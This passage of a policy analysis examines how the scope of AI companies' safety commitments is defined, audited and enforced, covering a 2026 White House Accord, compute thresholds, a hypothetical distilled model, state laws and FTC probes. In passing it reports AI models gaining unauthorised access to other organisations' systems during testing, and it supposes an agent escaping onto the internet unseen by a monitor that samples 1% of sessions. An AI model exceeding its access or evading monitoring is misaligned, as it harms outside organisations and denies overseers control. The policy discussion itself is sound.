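The Accord applies to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" but does not define a frontier model. The six signatories accepted by signing that it applies to them, so for them the only uncertainty is which of their models it covers. The first layer refers to a company's "models", without the word "frontier". Taken literally, this requires a company that builds one frontier model to monitor every other model it builds, including a small one that sorts email. No company is likely to accept that reading, and most would probably apply the controls to their strongest models and set the cutoff themselves.

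It is unclear whether the Accord covers a specialised biology model, just as it was unclear whether the 2023 commitments covered the drug-discovery tool. The Accord names biosecurity as an area to monitor, which suggests that it is meant to include the model, but the developer could reply that a narrow scientific tool is not a frontier model. An outside auditor could not settle the question from the Accord's text, and a company that chooses what its auditor examines might never raise it.

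The companies could borrow a definition, such as the Frontier Model Forum's, which has a twelve-month window and would be broad enough to include many models besides the flagships. The NSA's threshold would be a poor substitute because it concerns only cyber abilities, and an audit whose scope was classified would be of little use to customers or investors.

### What an independent audit would have to prove

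Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that the Accord's main fault is calling for independent assessments without defining independence, assessors' qualifications or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assurance and might gain business from stricter requirements, but her argument holds regardless. Her example is an assessor who helped to design the controls and then reports favourably on them, which the Accord does not rule out.

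Desai also warned that customers may mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and state what they did not examine. The government has not filled these gaps. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method.

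The words "operating as intended" cause a further problem, because the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer designs its monitoring system to review one in every hundred of its agents' sessions, and an auditor finds that it does. The control is operating as intended, although it misses 99% of the sessions and might easily overlook an agent that has escaped onto the internet. The public would learn much more if auditors also had to judge whether the controls were adequate, but auditors would then need a standard that the company had not written alone.

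Some signatories could argue that they have already begun to keep this promise. The Accord allows an "evaluator" in place of an auditor, so METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report might count, as might the work by METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face incident. But neither review was a general examination of whether the company's controls worked.

### Deadlines and progress by December

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Its original text had no dates. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence, would lead it with three other officials. One is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies. Crowell & Moring noted that the Force was to report on the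 risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027.

Members of the Force met the six signatories on 3 December, and the White House then announced the first deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor |
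| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet and review compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to check. In October, a company without an auditor could say it had never promised to have one by a particular date, but it won't be able to say that from January 2027. The last item is weaker than the others because a company that aimed to hold a meeting and failed would arguably have kept its commitment.

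Oddly, the companies are to hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the controls. Until those standards exist, an auditor has little to measure the controls against. The auditor could use the month to get to know the company and might even help improve the standards, although helping with them would raise Desai's concern about assessors who judge their own work.

Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports that the signatories also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed that standards are needed for auditing internal safety controls. The Forum is a sensible place to do this work quickly, because it already has a definition of a frontier model and has written shared guidance before. But it is an industry body, and standards that companies write for their own auditors will be more credible if outsiders also have a say in them.

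By 4 December no signatory appeared to have publicly named an auditor. This did not breach the agreement, because almost four weeks remained before the deadline. The reported terms do not require a company to name its auditor even after hiring one, so a lack of news in January would not prove that a company had missed the deadline. The White House could resolve this uncertainty by publishing a list of the auditors.

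### The definition of "super intelligence"

On the day of the Accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The order's text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* gives the new term the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in an existing federal law. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, that law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. The new term would therefore include a program that recommends films, and the order does not yet single out the most powerful systems.

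This definition was meant to be provisional. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new one for Congress to enact. He had to advise whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI, and which other laws would need changing. By early December there was no public sign of a proposal. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order requires him to submit the proposal to the president but does not require anyone to publish it.

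Even a published definition would not automatically fill the gap in the Accord, because the companies promised to control *frontier models*, while the Accord's title uses "super intelligence" as the name of the technology as a whole. A new definition based on high capability could still give the signatories a threshold to adopt. But if Congress used it to replace the definition of AI in older laws, ordinary systems covered by those laws might fall outside them. The Mondaq article also warns that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes.

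Trump has also tried to spread the term beyond the government. In late November he wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would soon make it mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reported that a binding rule would probably need a formal process, including a cost analysis, and could be challenged on free-speech grounds. Neither the White House nor the regulator immediately gave details. If the rule took effect before a new definition did, companies might have to describe even film recommendation software to investors as super intelligence.

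## One model under every definition

Anthropic and OpenAI have each made promises under at least five definitions of a covered model: those of the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul summit, the EU Code, the 2026 Accord and the company's own policy. The same model can meet some of these definitions but not others.

Heron is a hypothetical model. Its developer trained it with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, partly on text from a larger, more capable model that the company has never released. (Engineers call this distillation, and the larger model the teacher.) Heron comes a close second on general benchmarks but first on a test of hacking. The company's staff use it for ten weeks, and the company then sells it to subscribers as a "preview". The company has signed all the voluntary commitments.

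| Definition | Ten weeks of internal use | Preview | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Disputed | Disputed | "current industry frontier" |
| White House, September 2023 | Disputed | Disputed | "produced by the company" |
| Seoul commitments, in AGORA's copy | Covered | Covered | "match or exceed" |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Not covered, unless Anthropic finds significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research | Covered | Publicly available |
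| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Covered | Covered | "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Disputed | Disputed | 10²⁵ operations, and what counts towards them |
| Executive Order 14409 | Known only to the government | Known only to the government | The NSA's classified threshold |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Disputed | Disputed | "frontier models" |
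| Frontier Model Forum's definition | Covered | Covered | Better than everything widely deployed for at least twelve months |

Under the July 2023 text, whether Heron is in scope depends on the date of the comparison. If the frontier means the models of that summer, Heron is in scope because it easily beats GPT-4. If the frontier is updated as new models are released, Heron is out of scope because it ranks second. Its first place in hacking makes no difference, because the comparison is of "overall" power.

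The September text has the same problem with dates and a second problem with the word "produced". The company has already "produced" the teacher, so Heron may not beat the company's best model. The company could then say it owes no report on Heron, and it would owe none on the teacher either, because it never released the teacher. If it always kept its strongest model internal and sold distilled versions, it might never have to test or report on anything. The text doesn't say that a research model must become a finished product to count as "produced", though critics could argue that it must.

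OpenAI's framework covers Heron best, because a model that leads a hacking test clearly could reach a cyber threshold. The company could still dispute whether a preview is a "major" deployment that requires it to publish results. The preview label matters less than it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, since most of these definitions depend on the model, not the name of the release.

### Heron and the EU threshold

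Heron's own training run is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the computation its teacher model used to generate synthetic data may also count. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), this computation counts only if the data is not public, and the total includes computation used to generate data the developer discarded. The computation used to train the teacher does not count.

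Heron therefore crosses the threshold if the teacher used more than 2 × 10²⁴ operations to generate Heron's training data. A teacher that uses a trillion parameters for each token, at about two operations per parameter, would reach that figure after generating a trillion tokens. If the developer kept only the best tenth of the teacher's answers, 100 billion tokens of them in Heron's training data would be enough to reach it.

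The developer could leave this computation out of the total by publishing the data, but avoiding the rules this way would help rivals, who could train on the same text. A more ordinary difficulty is that the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure, so a developer that honestly estimated a total of 8 × 10²⁴ might have used 1.04 × 10²⁵.

The threshold only creates a presumption, though, so a close second could still meet the Act's test of matching or exceeding the most advanced models, whatever its training compute.

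### How quickly a model loses first place

Definitions that depend on rank are harder to use because the leading model changes often. The research institute Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has worked out which model led on each day since March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days. The lead then changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held first place for about seven weeks.

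Heron's ten weeks of internal use are longer than that. A model could be the best in the world when employees start using it and second-best by the time customers can buy it. Under the moving reading of the July 2023 text, the company would have to protect the model's weights at first but would not have to publish a report at release.

Epoch's count includes cases where a company overtook itself, as OpenAI did when o1 replaced o1-mini, so it overstates how often the leading *company* changed. This is still the right count for the July text, because a new model has to beat every released model, whoever built it. Epoch also counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

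Epoch gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a score of 161.00, against 161.29 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The uncertainty range for each score is more than eleven points wide. If the White House signatories had used Epoch's index, the 0.29-point gap would have put Fable 5 out of scope on the moving reading.

A twelve-month window covers many more models. In mid-June 2026, the best model more than a year old in Epoch's table was OpenAI's o3-pro, which scored below 150. More than twenty newer models scored at least 150, including Google's inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash and several Chinese open-weight models. The Forum's definition would have covered roughly all of them, while the strictest version of the July text covers only a model that takes first place. A company can apply the twelve-month rule with some confidence, because a model that a rival released last week doesn't affect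 whether the company's own model is covered.

### How many models a compute threshold covers

Fixed compute thresholds don't depend on rank, but they cover more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed several thresholds. They projected the world's total AI computing power, estimated how much of it developers would use to train released models, and divided that among large and small models in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. They ran the forecast 1,000 times with different assumptions. These are the median results:

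| Rule | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ operations, total by end of year | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10²⁶ operations, total by end of year | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new models that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The first two rows are running totals and the third is an annual count, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. The medians still imply about 48 new models above 10²⁵ in 2028, roughly three times as many as the relative rule would add.

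The 90% range for the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 runs from 103 to 306. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, the actual counts always fell within the predicted ranges, but sometimes far from the median. For 2021, the median prediction was nine models within a factor of ten of the largest, and the actual number was 19. Their database also leaves out many less prominent models, so the totals are probably too low. But they counted models worldwide, including some that developers will never offer in the EU.

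A relative compute rule would keep the workload of a regulator or auditor stable, but it would not cover Heron. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, though it labels the estimate speculative. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that would start at 5 × 10²⁵, about six times Heron's training compute. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest training run, which a rival may keep secret.

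Kumar and Manning describe a version in which a regulator fixes the comparison for three months at a time. Voluntary commitments could similarly name their reference models every quarter. The White House named its reference models in July 2023, and nobody has updated the list.

### Objections to compute, and the replies

The most serious objection is that a model's abilities increasingly depend on computation after training. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers and performs better when given more time. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming. They think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Caputo (2025)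 argues that rules based on the scale of initial training lose much of their value if companies stop relying on that scale for progress.

Distillation, a form of model reuse that Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) identified, is a second problem, and Heron illustrates it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting the teacher model's training as well, warning that omissions let developers game the total. If Heron's teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, counting that training would raise Heron's total to at least 5.8 × 10²⁵. But the same rule would cover a tiny mobile phone model distilled from the same teacher, so it would replace one kind of error with another.

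A developer may not know how much compute went into the teacher model. In 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges, according to the Atlantic Council. If each answer had 2,000 tokens and Claude used a trillion parameters per token, generating the answers would have taken about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, or around 1% of the EU threshold. The token and parameter counts are guesses, but the estimate suggests that counting only the compute used to generate the teacher's answers will rarely bring this kind of copying into scope.

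The third problem is that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V4 Pro, released in April 2026, with 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU threshold. The model scores 149.7 on the index, almost the same as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier and, by Epoch's speculative estimate, used about seven times as much compute. V4 Pro also scores higher than Grok 4, which may have used about fifty times as much compute as V4 Pro. The Center for Data Innovation adds that the 10²⁶ threshold had no strong technical basis.

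Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) treats a threshold as a means to an end and calls for a mechanism for updating it. The Institute for Law & AI argues that some threshold is necessary but that every threshold will become obsolete, so somebody must be able to change it.

These replies support using compute as a first filter, as the California working group proposed, but not as the only test. Updating the compute threshold would not help much with reasoning models, because a trained model's capability also depends on how long it runs. Lowering the EU threshold enough to include Heron would also bring in many models that are no good at hacking.

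Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to using dangerous abilities as the trigger. A company whose duties begin only when it discovers such an ability has a reason not to look for one. OpenAI's wording reduces this problem because a "plausible chance" is enough to require the tests, but OpenAI still judges what is plausible.

### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead. Their sample wording would apply a law to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration.

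If Heron's developer spends that much, the rules clearly apply to Heron during training, through the ten weeks of internal use and after the sale, and they apply to the teacher too. The company would report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to produce a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. Its duties would be the same whether it called Heron a new model, an update or a preview.

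This approach also covers dangers that no definition of a model can capture. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or let an employee sabotage its safety systems. Two models might also be dangerous together, such as a skilled autonomous agent and a much weaker model that can explain how to make a biological weapon.

One weakness is that a company could split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already deal with such tricks in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. Their reply is weaker for voluntary commitments, which courts don't enforce, but the problem is also smaller because a company can sign on behalf of its whole group.

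The proposal's more serious weakness is that it misses dangerous models from companies that spend less. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A small firm could further train one of these open-weight models for hacking while spending far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have a very good answer to the risks from models behind the frontier, beyond strengthening the systems such models might attack.

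Words like "major" and "substantial" would also revive some of the old arguments. OpenAI could have said that releasing GPT-4.1 was not a major decision, just as it said that the model was not a frontier model. Regular reports would make this matter less, because the company would have to describe any important new abilities by the next deadline. Anthropic's Risk Reports already work partly this way, but they still depend on a definition of which internal models to include. A company that wanted to avoid Heron's disputes could promise to report on its strongest models every quarter, whether or not it had released them.

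## What enforces a commitment without a court

Even a clear promise to publish a quarterly report does little unless somebody notices a missing one and the company cares how they react. Courts do not enforce most of the commitments companies have made since 2023, so pressure to keep them has to come from people who grade, criticise, work for, buy from, invest in or audit the companies. Since January 2026, however, the largest developers have also risked a fine in California if they ignore their own frameworks.

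### Public scorecards

A scorecard lets people compare companies without reading their safety frameworks. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July on 37 indicators in six areas. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew best, each deciding how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six areas.

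| Company | Overall score (A+ is 4.3) | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The framework grades use indicators from SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ratings of frameworks. The indicators cover how a company identifies risks, whether its thresholds are measurable, how it reduces the risks, and who is responsible.

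This kind of pressure hardly depends on scope clauses. The institute chose the companies mainly from a public leaderboard of models and assessed each company's testing of its current flagship model, so no company could avoid a bad grade by saying its model wasn't at the frontier. But a company can lose marks for omitting something it never promised, as in Wang and colleagues' study, so a low grade doesn't show that it broke a commitment. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

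There is little sign that the grades restrain companies. In the fourth edition, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Anthropic still came first, with the same C+ as in the previous edition. xAI fell from a D to an F and, for the first time, did not return the survey. Meta rose from a D to a D+ after publishing a more detailed framework, but legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with the index.

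### Watchdogs and journalists

Watchdog groups and reporters compare what a company promised with what it did, then ask it to explain the difference. They need a promise specific enough to quote and an event with a clear date. Google accepted that the Seoul commitments covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its critics could keep asking for the missing test results until it published them. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, which left its critics with less to quote.

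Publicity has more often led companies to publish documents and explanations than to change their release decisions. None of the campaigns over Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.3-Codex delayed or reversed a release. Publicity also works poorly for internal deployment, because outsiders usually don't know what to ask about.

### Staff

Employees can see what happens before release, but they may lose their jobs if they report it. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. A large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, so an employee can report a particular broken promise without having to prove that anyone was in danger.

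The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who noticed a missed test while working on something else might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It does not cover reports to journalists or watchdog groups. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter.

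A good whistleblowing policy may not be enough if employees are afraid to use it. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's policy reasonable but said Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. As far as is publicly known, none of the main disputes over scope began with an employee's report. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports received under the law, which should show whether employees are using it.

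### Customers, investors and insurers

Customers can ask a developer for evidence of its safeguards and buy elsewhere if the answer is poor. But they need to know which models the safeguards cover, or they may assume that a promise about the developer's flagship model also applies to the cheaper one they are buying.

So far, customers do not appear to have punished Anthropic after it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Its stock market filing in October showed that more than 1,900 customers had paid it at least $1 million over the past year, nearly double the number in April, before the disclosure, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. Sales might have grown even faster without the disclosure, but it clearly did not drive most large customers away.

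Governments are unusually powerful customers, and in the best-documented case, one pushed a company to relax its limits. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and that Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. But the institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all retreated between 2024 and 2026 from earlier bans on military use, so government contracts may weaken a commitment as easily as strengthen it.

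Investors exert pressure partly through disclosure rules. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its important risks, and misleading investors can be expensive. In November, such a disclosure revealed that Anthropic considered its threshold for automated AI research met. There is no sign that investors demanded restraint. In October, they were expected to value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

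An insurer that could check which models and safeguards its policy covered could charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. Some of the necessary tools are appearing. Desai describes a joint service from the accountants' body AICPA and the certifier AIUC, which combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. But no insurer is publicly known to have made a frontier developer keep a safety commitment.

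### Who chooses, pays and hears from the auditor

An auditor can examine records that customers and journalists never see, but usually works for the company being audited. The White House Accord leaves most of the audit terms to the companies, while Illinois's SB 315 sets more of them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes SB 315 as the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The details below come from the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed its first chamber.

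| | White House Accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | The company |
| Who pays? | Not specified | The company, but payment cannot depend on the result |
| What about conflicts of interest? | Not specified | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the report must disclose conflicts |
| What may the auditor see? | Not specified | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents |
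| Who publishes the findings? | Nobody has to | The company, which must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days |

The Illinois rules are much better, but they still give the company considerable control. It can require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking. It also makes the redactions, though it must describe and justify them. The ban on financial interests does not clearly exclude a firm that helped design the controls it is auditing, which was Desai's example. The auditing standards that the law requires auditors to follow may exclude such a firm.

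The auditor mainly reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could receive a favourable report by following it. The audits begin in 2028, so there is no evidence yet of their effect. METR's voluntary review of Anthropic's Risk Report is the nearest precedent, and it may have influenced Anthropic's later decision to declare its automated research threshold met.

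### When a broken promise becomes deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices in the United States. Since 1983, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, has considered a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

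A safety promise can meet this test. Suppose a company advertises that it tests every frontier model for catastrophic risks before release, then sells an untested one. The FTC would have to show that reasonable customers thought the promise covered that model and that the promise mattered to them. A clear and prominent scope clause would help the company much more than one hidden in a technical document, because the agency considers the overall impression a statement gives. If the wording has two reasonable meanings and one is misleading, the company is still responsible for the misleading one.

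OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex, which relied on a disputed reading of one row in a table, would therefore be weaker under Section 5. But the FTC would have trouble showing that the row mattered to customers, few of whom know or care which safeguards OpenAI uses internally. Section 5 is better suited to broad claims that a product is safe than to the details of a framework. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company violates the order.

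On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) cited a New York Post report that the investigation had been under way for months. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that a senior official described it as an inquiry into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers.

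Two weeks later the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. In demands of more than 50 pages each, it asked for records on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other companies.

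The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is comparing what the companies told customers with what they did. It is also looking at whether they took reasonable precautions. A failure to do so could support an unfair-practices case even if they had promised nothing. News reports on the demands do not mention safety frameworks, though the records on safeguards could include them. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that at the beginning of October the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

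On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on similar grounds, alleging under their own consumer protection laws that it had misled people about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that they want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for younger users. The courts have not yet tested the allegations. Because the suits concern general claims about a consumer product, arguing about which models are at the frontier is unlikely to help OpenAI.

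### State laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must address ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and internal use. The developer decides what to promise on each subject, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the developer doesn't comply.

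The law defines who is covered in two steps:

1. A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If training is still under way, the amount the developer intends to use counts.
2. A *large frontier developer* also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates.

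A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue could train a model above the threshold without having to write a framework. It would still have to publish a basic report on the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Heron, the hypothetical model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, would fall far below the threshold despite having the top score on a hacking test. If its developer's framework covered Heron anyway, lawyers could argue over whether the duty to comply applied to a model outside the legal definition.

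SB 53 settles the timing dispute between Google and its critics by requiring a developer to publish its report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model. A large developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments. Giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so the law does not require a public report for the kind of outside test in which Claude models reached real systems.

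New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of California's law and New York's amended one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. Most of it also takes effect in January 2027, with the framework duty following a year later. Developers in Illinois will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments.

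These fines are small for the companies concerned. In one year, each of Anthropic's 1,900 largest customers paid it at least as much as California's maximum fine for a single violation. Several violations could cost a company more, and a public finding that it had broken a commitment would probably harm it more than the fine. But only the attorney general can sue, so a watchdog group that finds a breach has to persuade the attorney general to do so.

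The definitions may also change. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates, considering whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it. A federal law could also override the state ones. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order discouraging state regulation of AI. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the order "outrageous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

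### Whether enforcement punishes ambitious promises

If the state enforces whatever a company writes, the company has a reason to write less. If one developer promises a full assessment every six months, another promises to assess its models "regularly", and both take six months and three days, only the first has clearly broken its framework. Deception law creates the same incentive, because a company cannot mislead anyone with a safety claim it never made.

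OpenAI's behaviour is consistent with this worry. The framework it now uses for California's law has a table of risk tiers that leaves out the safeguards listed in its Preparedness Framework. This does not prove that OpenAI was trying to avoid enforcement, because it may have wanted one document for several legal regimes.

California's law limits the problem in several ways. A developer must address all ten subjects, although it can be vague about them. It can revise a promise it finds too demanding, but it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Moving a promise to another document may not remove all liability, since the law prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If OpenAI kept telling the public that it followed its Preparedness Framework when it did not, it could still be liable.

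The law also protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. That protection does not cover the duty to follow the framework, so an honest company that finished an assessment three days late, as Anthropic once did, could still be in breach. Because the penalty has to reflect the severity of the violation, such a company should face a small penalty at most, but its lawyers might still advise it to remove the deadline.

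Reputation provides some incentive in the other direction, since the developer with the most detailed commitments can earn a better grade from the Future of Life Institute and perhaps more trust from customers and staff. That incentive is not enough, judging by how many companies weakened their pledges in 2026. A more reliable remedy is a common minimum, such as the EU Code's deadlines for signatories, because a company gains nothing by leaving out a duty that applies to it anyway. States could keep enforcing each company's own framework on top of that minimum, with low penalties for small, promptly disclosed lapses and high ones for concealment.

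### How the main disputes ended

Some of the changes below might have happened without the objections.

| Dispute | Who objected, and how | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's deleted White House promises, 2025 | The Midas Project, by publicising the deletion | A co-founder said Anthropic still intended to honour them |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Journalists, with questions; PauseAI UK and 63 parliamentarians, with an open letter | Google published more test results and later named three testers, but set no timetable for future reports |
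| GPT-4.1, 2025 | Journalists, with questions | OpenAI explained its position but published no system card |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | The Midas Project, by alleging a breach of SB 53 | No enforcement action was public five days after the release; OpenAI later designated another document as its legal framework |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2026 | Bloggers and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, with public criticism | Anthropic did not restore the pledge |
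| OpenAI's and Anthropic's test incidents, 2026 | The European Commission and the FTC, with formal demands for information | Both companies had already paused some work and tightened monitoring; neither authority had announced a finding by early December |

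## When reciprocity and reputation hold a commitment together

A company may keep a promise because its rivals are keeping theirs and would stop if it cheated, even if no regulator or customer would punish it. Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can respond to what the others did earlier. A simple version shows how much a company must stand to lose before it will keep a promise, and how an unclear scope clause can lead it to break one.

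### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose several AI companies have promised to test every frontier model before release. In each period, perhaps a quarter, a company can keep the promise or break it. Its choice depends on five quantities:

- *g*, what it gains from one breach, for example by launching before a rival
- *L*, what cooperation is worth to it each period, through public trust or less pressure to rush
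- *δ*, the weight it gives the next period relative to this one, between 0 and 1
- *p*, the probability that others notice a breach and blame it
- *f*, the probability that others wrongly blame a company that kept its promise

Blame ends the cooperation for good.

Let *V* be the present value of ongoing cooperation to an honest company. The company receives L now and, with probability 1 − f, avoids false blame and faces the same prospects next period. So V = L + δ(1 − f)V, which gives V = L / (1 − δ(1 − f)).

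A company that cheats once gains g but raises its chance of losing the cooperation from f to p. The loss comes a period later, so it is worth δV today. Keeping the promise therefore pays if

δ(p − f)L / (1 − δ(1 − f)) ≥ g

The left side is the expected cost of a breach. With g = 10, L = 2 and δ = 0.9, small changes in p and f decide whether the promise holds:

| Chance of noticing a breach (p) | Chance of false blame (f) | Expected cost of a breach | Does keeping the promise pay? |
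|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 20 = 14.4 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 20 = 7.2 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 10.5 ≈ 6.6 | No |

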